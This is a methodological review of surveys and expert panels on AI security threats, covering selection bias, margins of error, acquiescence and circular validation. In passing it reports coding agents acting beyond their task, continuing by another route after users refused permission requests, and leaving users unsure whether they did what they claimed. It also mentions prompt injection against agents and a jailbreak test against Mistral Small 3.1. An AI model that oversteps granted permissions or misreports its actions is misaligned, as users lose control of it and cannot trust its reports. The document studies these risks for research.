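Two earlier studies reported similar findings. Grosse and colleagues cite Boenisch and colleagues (2021) as evidence that practitioners worried little about AI security. Bieringer and colleagues (2022), as Mink and colleagues summarise them, found that practitioners sometimes failed to distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security problems and considered the ordinary problems more relevant. Defences specific to machine learning came up in only some of the interviews, and some participants saw the threat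 as someone else's responsibility.

All three studies were done before developers began connecting language models to email, files and company databases. Their participants mostly built models that classify or predict.

### Developers of agents in 2026

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who were building agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with causes on one side, consequences on the other and the team's safeguards in between.

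These developers knew about attacks that most of the participants in 2023 had not considered. Ten mentioned attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data their agents could reach, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal information or intellectual property. A developer whose agent handled bank transactions wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. Another had found in testing that an attacker could take over the agent and control the machine it ran on. Developers in general may know less, because Lee and colleagues chose people from a single company who had already worked on the risks of agents.

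The developers talked about the risks that came to mind, and one who didn't mention a leak may still have built an agent that could cause one. The figure of ten therefore doesn't measure how many agents are open to attack. The interviews are better evidence of what developers can see of their own products, and they show that the old problem of divided knowledge had got worse.

Fifteen of the 35 practitioners had limited control over risks in components that other teams had built, or thought that managing those risks was not their job. One agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability that the tool's team did not consider a priority. Another product combined agents from different teams, and its developer had trouble finding out which agent had caused a failure. If a researcher asked either developer what an attacker could reach, the answer would depend on code that the developer had not written.

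Nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance or expertise. One described having "zero resources available". When people in this position call a threat realistic, they may be relying on personal judgement or experience with older kinds of AI.

### What people approve without knowing it

In 2023, a company's settings largely determined what its model could do. A coding agent can now ask for more access while it works, and the user decides whether to grant it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied these decisions by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115 others (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

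In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the two groups contained different people and the survey offered fixed answers. But 62.6% of the survey respondents also said they sometimes doubted that an agent had done what it claimed, which is a reason to doubt their stated understanding. One interviewee said he understood only what he could observe, and another said he couldn't tell what instructions an agent was giving to the smaller agents it had started.

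Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and actual behaviour may be worse. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of requests. That figure doesn't show carelessness by itself, because most of the requests may have been harmless. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took many actions beyond its task, and participants had explicitly approved most of them.

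Practitioners' answers about what a system can access may be less reliable for coding agents than for older systems. If an engineer uses a coding agent, a researcher might ask her whether it can read files that contain customers' addresses. She may say no because she would never allow an agent to access sensitive data, as 61.7% of respondents said they wouldn't. But if she skimmed a request and let the agent read the whole folder containing those files, her answer is wrong. One interviewee gave an agent access to a workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by a different route and couldn't tell whether it was still complying with his refusals. The agents' logs would be a better source than either man's memory, and 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of this kind.

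### Which answers from 2023 are out of date

The answers about queries are the most out of date. In 2023, a company whose staff used an internal assistant could truthfully have said that outsiders couldn't query its model, and the researchers would have classed it as giving outsiders no access. If the assistant now reads incoming email or web pages, a stranger can get text into the model's input without an account or permission to send queries. Limiting the number of queries doesn't help much, since one message may be enough.

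Answers about outputs have the same weakness. In most of the attacks the survey covers, the attacker learns something from what the model returns. But an agent that can send email or open a web address can send data directly to the attacker, so a company may leak data even if nobody outside it can see the model's outputs.

The answers about training data and suppliers are less outdated, because an agent's model still learns from data and companies still adapt models that others have trained. Poisoning and backdoors are possible through those channels whether or not the model can use tools. The questions still make sense, though the percentages may have changed since 2023.

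One question in the 2023 form came close to addressing the new problem. Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the "test data" came from public sources, and their paper uses that term for the inputs a model receives once it is in use. Many practitioners use it for examples held back to evaluate a model, so some respondents may have answered a different question. The published results include only how the answers correlate with other factors, not how many people gave each answer.

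Neither of the 2026 studies counts how many agents read outside content. To find out, a researcher would have to ask developers what outside content their agent reads, what private data it can reach, and what it can send or change without human approval. A developer could check most of this against the agent's configuration and logs before answering.

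## Who answers and whom they represent

A survey's percentages may not hold for systems outside the survey, even if every respondent describes their own system correctly. Selection bias arises when the people who answer differ from the people the claim is about. It has little effect on a claim that some systems give attackers access, but it can invalidate a claim about how many do, or about how many practitioners consider a threat realistic.

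### Ways of choosing respondents

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of online shops with an AI assistant let strangers write to it. Her population is every online shop with an AI assistant. For a probability sample, she needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the population, and a random number generator to pick shops from it. In the simplest version, every shop on the list has the same chance of selection. Baltes and Ralph (2020) point out in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* that recruiting on social networks or stopping people on a street corner isn't random in this sense, though researchers often call it random.

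Without a list, the researcher can take a convenience sample by asking whoever is easy to reach, such as friends who run shops. In a purposive sample, she chooses shops for a reason, perhaps to include one customer of each large software supplier. An expert panel is also a purposive sample. In a snowball sample, each shop owner suggests others. This reaches people who aren't on any list, but it favours the well connected and may never get outside one circle of acquaintances.

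Baltes and Ralph don't think probability samples are always better. A researcher studying how attacks happen may learn more from five well-chosen engineers than from 500 chosen at random. Researchers go wrong when they choose people by convenience and then report percentages as if they described a whole industry.

Probability samples are rare in research on software. Baltes and Ralph reviewed 120 articles published between 2014 and 2019 in four leading journals and conferences, and found 204 cases in which researchers had selected something to study, usually code but sometimes people. Researchers used purposive sampling in 73% of cases and convenience sampling in 11%. They used probability sampling only 17 times, and in 11 of those they drew at random from a sample that had already been chosen in another way, so the results represent only that earlier sample.

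One likely reason is that there is "nothing like a phone book" of software developers or companies, even for a single country. AI practitioners are at least as hard to list. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, so there is no register of the people who do it, as there is for licensed doctors. They also have many job titles. Some respondents to the 139-practitioner survey called themselves "technologist", "consultant" or "CEO". According to Baltes and Ralph, the nearest thing to a public list of developers is the registered users of a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, but such a list omits every developer who has never signed up.

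### Recruiting the 139 practitioners

To recruit the 139 practitioners surveyed in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) began with the first two authors' personal contacts. They also advertised on social media, but direct messages brought in more people, including strangers, so they joined Slack communities and wrote to members individually. One community was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing and defending models against attacks, so its members had probably already thought about the threats in the questionnaire.

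Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined, explaining that they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic, or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their absence raises the apparent level of concern about attacks. If half of the 139 respondents had called a threat relevant, adding nine people who called it irrelevant would have lowered the figure from 50% to 47%. That change is small, but an unknown number of others may have ignored the message for the same reasons.

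A tenth person refused, citing confidentiality. Such refusals could reduce the number of attacks reported, since a company that has had an embarrassing incident has more to keep confidential.

The 139 respondents also included 35 academics without industry experience, so the survey had about 104 practitioners, not the 139 it is known for. Grosse and colleagues had planned to compare academics with industry, but some academics told them that the questions were too specific to industry. The researchers warn that they may have underestimated how often attacks happen, because pure academics probably have no commercial systems to attack. For example, if 10% of all respondents reported a certain attack but none of the academics did, the rate among the other 104 would be about 13%.

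The academics probably had the opposite effect on judgements of whether a threat is relevant. Practitioners who dismissed an attack often cited something about their own system. For example, 14 considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders could not reach their data. An academic who knows poisoning from research papers has no such system in mind and so has less reason to dismiss it. The 35 academics may therefore have made attacks look rarer and threats look more realistic, so a reader can't correct for their influence by adjusting every percentage in the same direction.

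### How selection changes a percentage

Survey statisticians can calculate the size of the error if they know who tends to answer. A firm's response propensity, written ρ, is the probability that it ends up among the respondents, which depends on whether the invitation reaches it and whether it agrees to take part. Let y be its answer, with 1 for "we have been attacked" and 0 for "we have not". The bias in the reported share is then approximately:

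bias = Cov(ρ, y) / ρ̄

The numerator is the covariance between a firm's propensity to respond and its answer. It is positive if attacked firms are more likely to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if being attacked makes no difference. The denominator is the mean propensity, which is the overall response rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have hit 10% of firms. A survey about attacks interests these firms, so 30% of them answer, compared with 10% of the rest. If the researcher invites 1,000 firms, she gets the following result:

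| | Firms invited | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Not attacked | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

All 120 respondents answer truthfully, and 30 of them (25%) report an attack, although the true share is 10%. The formula gives the same error of 15 percentage points. The covariance is the average of ρ × y (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03) minus the product of the two averages (0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012), which is 0.018. Dividing this by 0.12 gives a bias of 0.15.

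The bias can also make attacks look rarer than they are. If lawyers forbid most of the attacked firms to answer, so that 5% of those firms respond while the others still respond at 10%, only about 5% of respondents will report an attack.

*Estimating response probabilities*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, uses the term non-ignorable nonresponse for cases in which the thing a survey measures affects who responds. A survey about attacks on AI may well have this problem, since an attack gives a firm reasons both to talk and to keep quiet.

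A researcher who sees only the 120 replies can't tell that anything is wrong. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of people who did not answer the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, gives another version of the formula. In this version, the bias depends on the share of people who did not respond and on how much their answers would have differed from the respondents'. Researchers usually know the share but not the missing answers. When they recruit through social media and Slack, they may not know the share either, because they can't count the people who saw the invitation and ignored it.

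### The 6% margin of error

In the 271-practitioner survey, Grosse and colleagues state a margin of error of about 6% at a confidence level of 95%. The usual formula for a percentage p from n respondents is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is largest when p is 50%. With 271 respondents this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 271), or 0.0595, which matches their figure. If researchers drew many random samples of 271 practitioners, about 95% of the samples would give a result within six percentage points of the truth. The margin is narrower for smaller percentages, and would be about three points for the 6.6% of respondents who said that outsiders could access their training data.

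The researchers say they could not find a reliable estimate of the number of AI practitioners, so they assumed more than 50,000. The exact number hardly matters, because even for a population of 50,000, the usual correction for population size only reduces the margin of error from 5.95 to 5.94 points. The lack of a list of practitioners is a much greater problem, because the formula assumes a random sample and the researchers had no list to draw one from.

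The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling but not for selection bias. In the hypothetical survey of firms, 120 respondents give a margin of nearly eight points around the result of 25%, so the researcher would be confident that the true share was between 17% and 33%. If she invited 10,000 firms and 1,200 replied, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points, and she would be more confident in a wrong answer, since the true share is still 10%. Grosse and colleagues estimate that a margin of 2% would require several thousand participants (the formula gives about 2,400), but recruiting them from the same online communities would not make the sample more representative.

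Some of the survey's results could hold even if selection bias were large. Of the respondents, 71.6% had closed training data and 6.6% had open data. For the two groups to be equally common in reality, people with closed data would have to be almost 11 times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe. But 48.1% said that outsiders could not query their model and 39.5% said that they could, and these two groups could be equally common if the first were only about 1.2 times as likely to answer.

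### Whether matching demographics help

Grosse and colleagues defend their sample by arguing that it resembles the known population of AI practitioners. In both surveys, they compared their respondents with the more than 25,000 participants in a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The distributions of gender, age, academic degree and company size were similar.

Baltes and Ralph consider this kind of argument reasonable, because a sample that matches the population on the traits researchers can check is more likely to match it on the others. They add that a match doesn't guarantee this, and that the argument works only if somebody knows the true figures for the population. Kaggle's survey is large, but Kaggle had no complete list of practitioners to sample from either, and two surveys of volunteers can resemble each other because they miss the same people.

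The match on gender also results partly from how the researchers recruited. While recruiting for the 139-practitioner survey, they noticed they had too few women and went to women's communities to find more. For the later survey they monitored the gender ratio throughout, and one of the Slack communities they used was PyLadies, a group for women who program in Python. Adjusting the ratio was sensible, but it means the match is not evidence that the rest of the sample is typical.

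A sample's match to the population is most reassuring on traits that affect the answers. In the 139-practitioner survey, company size did not predict whether respondents had encountered an attack, so having the right mix of large and small companies is only weak evidence that the answers are representative. Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning tended to be more concerned, but the demographic comparison did not establish whether the sample had the right share of them.

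Respondents to the 271-practitioner survey were less likely than Kaggle's respondents to work in very small or very large teams. Their years of experience in AI were closer to Kaggle's figures for the United States than to its worldwide figures, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this may show a Western bias.

### Security staff, English speakers and Western firms

In the 271-practitioner survey, 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. The researchers had recruited in MLSecOps, a Slack community about the security of machine-learning systems. In the earlier survey, 10.8% of respondents worked for IT-security organisations, and they rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as significantly more relevant than other respondents did.

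Over-representation of IT-security organisations probably had a modest effect on the overall ratings. In the earlier survey, the 15 respondents from these organisations gave backdoors an average score of 3.0, and the other 124 gave them 1.6. These scores are rough because the researchers also assigned numbers to people who gave no rating. The average across both groups was about 1.75, but it would be about 1.63 if only 2% of respondents came from such organisations, to match a hypothetical 2% share of all practitioners. Over-representation of people who knew about attacks on machine learning could affect the ratings more, because that group was larger, with 40 respondents.

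Both surveys were in English, so practitioners who don't read English could not take part. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 77.1% of respondents worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe, while 2.5%, or about seven people, worked for companies based in East Asia. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. European companies might guard their training data more closely because of data-protection law, in which case the survey understates how much access outsiders have elsewhere. The researchers did not test this, and seven respondents would have been too few to show it.

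### People, firms and systems

Survey percentages describe respondents, but readers usually want to know about firms or systems, for which the percentages can be very different. For example, a bank might have 90 practitioners and 20 AI assistants, none of them open to messages from strangers, while nine small shops each have one practitioner and one open assistant. If all 99 practitioners answer, 9% of them report an open assistant, although 31% of the assistants are open and 90% of the firms have one.

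In an anonymous questionnaire, the researcher can't tell whether five respondents work for five firms or for one, so it is hard to correct for several answers from the same firm. In the 139-practitioner survey, some questions were about the respondent's own experience and others about the whole organisation. The researchers say they had not foreseen that participants might work on several projects. The later survey let people describe only one project, perhaps their favourite. That makes each answer clearer, but people don't choose a favourite at random. An engineer might prefer a new assistant to a fraud filter that has been running for five years, and the two may give outsiders very different access.

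### Better ways to find respondents

Many countries keep official registers of businesses, and a researcher could draw firms from one at random. She could ask each firm for a list of its AI systems, pick one at random, and question whoever runs it. This would give her a defined population and solve most of the unit problem, but it would be expensive. If one firm in ten builds or runs AI systems, and a third of those agree to take part, she would have to approach about 8,100 firms to get 271 respondents.

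A cheaper option is respondent-driven sampling, a stricter form of snowball sampling. The researcher starts with varied people who don't know one another, and each participant may recruit only a few others, typically three. Recruitment continues for many rounds, until the mix of answers stops changing. A mathematical model then corrects for people with many contacts being easier to reach. Baltes and Ralph note that researchers have used the method to find injecting drug users and sex workers, so it should be able to reach software developers. They also cite criticism that it is much less accurate than its users tend to think.

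People can decline to answer under either method. In the invented survey, the researcher had a complete list of firms and still got 25% instead of 10%. Reminders would not necessarily have helped. If they doubled both response rates, to 60% and 20%, the result would still be 25%, because attacked firms would still be three times as likely to respond. If they doubled only the attacked firms' rate, the result would rise to 40%. According to a report from the US National Academies, extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may increase the bias in some estimates.

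A better use of the same effort is to contact a small random sample of the nonresponding firms repeatedly until nearly all of them have answered one or two questions. In the example, 70 of the 880 nonresponding firms, or 8%, had suffered an attack. If the follow-up produces that figure, the researcher can combine it with the 25% from the first round by calculating 0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 8%, which gives about 10%, the true share. But this method requires a list of the firms that did not reply, which the researcher won't have if she recruited through a post on Slack.

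Paying respondents might also help. Grosse and colleagues paid nobody in either survey, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money. In the later survey, they found that many were keen to take part because the topic interested them. That interest is a likely source of selection bias in a survey about threats. Payment might bring in more careless answers, but also more practitioners who never think about security.

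Researchers can also correct the results afterwards by weighting. According to *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, also published by Statistics Canada, they commonly use poststratification or inverse propensity weighting. Poststratification weights each group to match its known share of the population. If 14% of respondents work for security companies but only 2% of practitioners do, each of these respondents gets a weight of one seventh, and everyone else gets a weight slightly above one. In inverse propensity weighting, each respondent's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that someone like them would answer.

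Weighting works if people within each group are equally likely to respond whatever their answer. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most adjustment methods assume this, and that the assumption is false in many practical situations. In the invented survey, weighting by company size or country would not correct the bias if attacked firms were more likely to answer in every size group and every country. Dividing the number of responses of each kind by the true response rate would give the correct totals of 100 attacked firms (30 / 0.3) and 900 others (90 / 0.1). But to learn that attacked firms respond at 30%, the researcher would need to know how many attacked firms there are, which is what she set out to discover.

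### Language models as stand-in respondents

Security experts are busy and often bound by confidentiality, so some researchers have considered asking language models to answer surveys in their place. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, using surveys about security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks.

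Six professionals (two managers, two analysts and two specialists) first answered a questionnaire about the use of AI in these centres. Six language models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, then received descriptions of the six people's jobs and workplaces and answered as each of them. Each model did this ten times, producing 60 sets of answers in total. The models' answers were only partly consistent from one run to the next and had low similarity to the humans' answers, with most scores at zero. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the six professionals also disagreed widely with one another, and a seventh might have matched them badly too.

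In a second test, Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the models to imagine the whole group of 20 practitioners from a published study and predict the distribution of its answers. Each model gave almost the same distribution every time, and the broad shape resembled that of the human answers. But most models did poorly on a measure that heavily penalises errors in rare answers, because they assigned too many people to options that few humans had chosen. In a survey of threats, this could distort the rare refusals, which are often the most informative answers.

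The third test used annual surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models' answers matched the practitioners' poorly in every year and did not follow changes in the practitioners' answers. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that the models tended towards moderate, generic answers even when told to play people with different jobs. They conclude that models are useful for trying out a questionnaire or suggesting hypotheses, but can't replace experts.

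Several of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may imitate practitioners better. But better imitation would not be enough to answer questions about access. Without information about a shop's settings, a model's answer about whether strangers can write to the shop's assistant is only a guess, based on the same published material as the threat framework.

Using a model to test a questionnaire before respondents see it is more promising. In the survey of 271 practitioners, a model answering as an engineer whose training data is 20% public might have exposed the missing answer option.

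## Confirmation bias, question wording and shared sources

Even well-chosen experts can agree with a threat framework for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The researchers may have invited people who were likely to approve. The experts may have wanted to be helpful, or they may have read the same papers that the researchers used to write the framework.

### Published expert validations

Researchers who develop AI threat frameworks often ask a small panel for approval, but what they ask the panel to approve varies. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a tool that drafts threat models for the bank JPMorgan Chase. Given a diagram of a banking system, the tool uses a language model to write a list of about 30 threats. Eight of the bank's security experts volunteered to judge the lists. Each expert rated each threat on one list, for a system they had already modelled by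 hand.

The 17 experts who rated Ladisa and colleagues' taxonomy of open-source attacks also did a harder task, sorting attacks into its top-level groups before seeing the whole taxonomy. Their choices matched the taxonomy in 234 of 311 cases. The version they used seems to have had at least four top-level groups, so random sorting would have matched in at most a quarter of cases.

In *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) classified ways of building AI agents, not threats to them, but they published their questionnaire, so readers can see exactly what the experts rated. Two threat frameworks, *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) and *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), relied on comments and discussion. The second adapts an established method for finding privacy threats.

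| Study | Who answered | What they saw first | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossman and colleagues | 8 experts at the authors' bank | Threats to a system they knew | Whether each of 246 threats "accurately reflects a realistic security threat" | 58% agree, 13% neutral, 30% disagree |
| Ladisa and colleagues, sorting | 17 experts | Top-level groups only | Which group each attack belongs to | 75% of choices matched |
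| Ladisa and colleagues, rating | The same 17 | The whole taxonomy | Its coverage, from 1 (low) to 5 (high) | 71% agreed it was complete |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 experts | The manuscript | Whether the taxonomy is "comprehensive, covering the essential architectural aspects", and a similar statement | Average of 4.63 out of 5 |
| *Securing Agentic AI* | 7 researchers and practitioners | The draft threat list | Categories, feasibility and relevance | Comments that the authors used to refine the list |
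| *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* | 3 academic and 2 industry experts | Threats from a case study and the literature | Validity, relevance and category of each threat | Joint decisions on what to include |

The scores measure different things, so they can't show which framework is better. But the bank's experts judged threats one at a time against a system they knew, and rejected nearly a third of them. Zhou's panel rated a broad statement about a whole taxonomy and gave it close to the maximum score. The difference may be partly because a language model wrote the bank's threats. It is also easier to reject a claim about a system one has worked on than a claim that a taxonomy is comprehensive.

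Crossman and colleagues also asked whether each threat was a "false positive", meaning not an actual threat or not possible. The experts said yes for 85 of the 246 threats, including 16 that the same expert had rated as realistic. Perhaps they thought these 16 were realistic in general but impossible on the system in question. If these 16 are not counted as realistic, the share of realistic threats falls from 58% to 51%.

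Some authors don't use a panel. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), Karagjaur's master's thesis at the University of Tartu, compares a threat model with a real language model, Mistral Small 3.1. The threat model scored 0.93 out of 1 for completeness, because the real system fully matched six of the seven components the threat model describes. This shows that the components exist, but not that the threat model lists every threat to them.

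Karagjaur also sent Mistral's model 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output, and 70% did so with a safety measure switched on. This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the threat model, but it covers only one kind of attack, while the threat model lists 24 variants. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) instead checks its categories against 133 recorded incidents.

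### Authors who look for support

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or accept evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to work out the rule by testing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed that it was something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets passed, so people became confident in a wrong answer. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and they could have discovered their mistake by testing a set that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3.

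Showing a framework only to people who are likely to approve of it is a similar mistake. JPMorgan's tool follows instructions based on how the bank's own security teams find threats, and all eight judges worked at the bank. They may have approved of some threats because they would have written the same ones. Their knowledge of the systems was a good reason to ask them, but outsiders would have been more likely to notice a threat that everyone at the bank overlooks.

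Authors can also interpret almost any result as support if they haven't decided what would count against the framework. Crossman and colleagues called their results "promising" when experts found 58% of the threats realistic. Ladisa and colleagues reported that their surveys "positively validated" the taxonomy, although five of 17 experts did not agree that it was complete. Zhou and colleagues described an average score of 4.17 out of 5 for the clarity of their decision model as "exceptional agreement". None of the three teams named a failing score. With a pass mark of 80%, the bank's tool would have failed on realism and the software taxonomy on completeness.

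Zhou and colleagues treated some criticism as support. They asked the experts which categories overlapped, and some replied that planning was connected to action, and that reliability, robustness and resilience were close in meaning. The researchers wrote that these comments "underscored the value" of keeping the categories apart. They may be right to separate the categories, but the survey can't be evidence for doing so if they would have counted both praise and objections as support. Elsewhere, they warn that the scores show only agreement within their panel.

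Ladisa and colleagues handled criticism better. They reported that the experts clearly disagreed with the name of one top-level group, and revised the taxonomy's names and arrangement in response.

Companies sometimes involve experts in a way that readers could mistake for validation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that asks outside experts to help imagine how AI could cause a catastrophe. The review praises the practice but argues that it isn't validation, and that outside experts should review the final threat models. The same problem arises in the LINDDUN study. Three threat-modelling experts helped decide which threats to include, and two industry experts helped finalise the list. Three academics and two industry experts then validated the framework. If these were the same five people, they were approving their own decisions.

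### Respondents who agree or want to please

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In American surveys in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave opposite statements to different groups of people. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. The two figures add up to 117%. They could not have exceeded 100% if people had answered only according to their opinions, so about one person in six would probably have agreed with either statement.

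The bank's data contain a possible sign of acquiescence. All 16 threats that an expert called both realistic and a false positive had received an "agree" rather than a "strongly agree", and they make up 15% of the 107 "agree" ratings. Most researchers combine the two levels of agreement, which treats a half-hearted "agree" as equal to a firm one.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI products, acknowledges that acquiescence may have affected its interviews with four experts. It still cites their "strong agreement" as evidence that the method would be useful in at least some situations.

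Respondents may also try to give the answer that the researcher wants. Psychologists call the cues to this answer demand characteristics, and the resulting changes in responses demand effects. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured these effects in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed that the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it.

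Dell and colleagues also made the interviewer's version obviously worse than the alternative, and respondents still preferred it. This is the most worrying result for threat surveys, because if people approve of a bad design to please its author, their approval is weak evidence that the design is good.

The effect is probably smaller among security engineers than it was in Bangalore, because engineers have less reason to defer to a researcher. People also tend to give fewer flattering answers on an anonymous online form than in an interview. But experts on a panel often know the authors or work for the same company, and they know whose framework they are judging.

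Zhou and colleagues' questionnaire made the desired answer clear. In the introduction, they told experts that there was "a significant need" for a structured framework and that they had filled the gap with "a comprehensive taxonomy". In the first rating question, they then asked whether the taxonomy was comprehensive.

### Questions that show the framework first

People find it hard to notice what is missing from a list they have just read. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each one was to blame. Other people saw a diagram that left out several of the main reasons. They should have added the share for those reasons to the category "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced car mechanics made the same mistake.

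Expert panels usually see a framework before they are asked what it omits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for checking AI systems. Six experts watched a 10-minute presentation before interviewers asked them whether the framework had any major gaps, though the interviewers had at least begun by asking how the experts' organisations evaluate AI. Zhou's panel read the full taxonomy and rated its completeness before they could write what was missing. One question gave cost as an example of a missing quality, and the experts' suggestions included adding cost. The wording makes it impossible to tell whether they thought of it themselves.

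*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) shows how people can approve of a method without noticing what it misses. Practitioners scored three methods for finding threats to a system that uses generative AI, and gave two of them relatively high scores for identifying relevant threats. Yet none of the three had found any threat related to excessive agency, where a system has too much power to act.

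The bank's experts may also have accepted the tool's answers because they were already filled in. The tool had assigned each threat to standard security categories, such as tampering or denial of service, which the experts could correct. They changed nothing for seven of the eight systems, and Crossman and colleagues concluded that they had felt no need to, but leaving a label alone takes no effort. No system's list had more than 35 threats, so at least 50 of the 85 false positives were on lists where the experts left every label unchanged. Perhaps they thought the labels were correct even for impossible threats, or barely looked at them. If the experts had labelled the threats without seeing the tool's labels, the researchers could have compared the two sets.

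The sorting exercise by Ladisa and colleagues avoided this problem, because the experts had to choose a group for each attack before they knew where the taxonomy placed it. It also gave the researchers 77 specific mismatches to investigate. After seeing the whole taxonomy, 14 of the same 17 experts approved of its structure, so the ratings revealed only three people with doubts. However, sorting can't test whether the taxonomy is complete, since the researchers supplied the attacks.

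### Experts who learned from the same sources

A validation is circular if the evidence for a framework comes from the framework's own sources. Ladisa and colleagues built their taxonomy partly from research papers, and the first people they invited to judge it included some who had written those papers. Zhou's panel included people whose papers were in the researchers' literature review. These people know the subject well but are poor judges of completeness. An author who checks the taxonomy for the attacks she has written about will find them, because the researchers read her paper.

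Practitioners who don't write papers may have learned about threats from a popular list, such as OWASP's. The participants in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* named prompt injection, data poisoning and sensitive information disclosure as the most valuable threats the methods had found. All three are on the OWASP list. The participants may have chosen them because they were the most serious threats to the system, or because the names were familiar.

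Experts can share a source and still have independent evidence. Two engineers who learned about prompt injection from OWASP might each try it on their own company's assistant. If it works on both, their reports are two pieces of evidence, because either test could have failed. If neither has tried it, they are repeating what OWASP told them.

The difference is large when many experts agree. In the earlier example, a practitioner would endorse an accurate framework with probability 0.9 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.7, so one endorsement raised a reader's confidence from 50% to about 56%. If ten such experts judge independently and all endorse the framework, the reader multiplies their likelihood ratios together:

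(0.9 / 0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 12.3

Odds of 12.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 92.5%. But if all ten repeat one source, the other nine add no evidence, and the probability stays at 56%. If they repeat three independent sources, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.7)³, or about 2.1, and the probability is 68%.

Readers rarely know how much the experts share, and even a small suspicion matters. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten are repeating one source, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of unanimous endorsement is then:

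- for an accurate framework, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.40
- for an inaccurate framework, 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.095

The ratio is about 4.2, so the reader's confidence rises only to 81%. Ten people repeating one source could easily all endorse an inaccurate framework, which ten independent experts would rarely do. Unanimity is therefore a reason to suspect a shared source as well as to believe the framework.

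If the ten experts are independent and only nine endorse the framework, the reader's confidence rises to 76%. If only eight endorse it, the reader's confidence falls below its starting level, to 45%, even though a paper could report that 80% of experts agreed.

Some methods, such as Delphi studies, deliberately let experts influence one another. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants saw charts of the first-round ratings and other people's reasons before deciding whether to revise their own ratings. This can correct mistakes, because experts may learn facts they had missed. But the second-round answers are no longer independent, so a reader can't multiply their ratios together.

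*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". According to this review, the most common failing of Delphi papers is to report consensus as if it showed that something works.

Language models used as judges can have the same weakness. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system in which language models write threats and a panel of language models scores them, and warns that the judges may share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats. Adding more judges of the same kind would not solve this because they could share those blind spots too, just as people who have all read the same list are not independent sources.

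### Remedies and their costs

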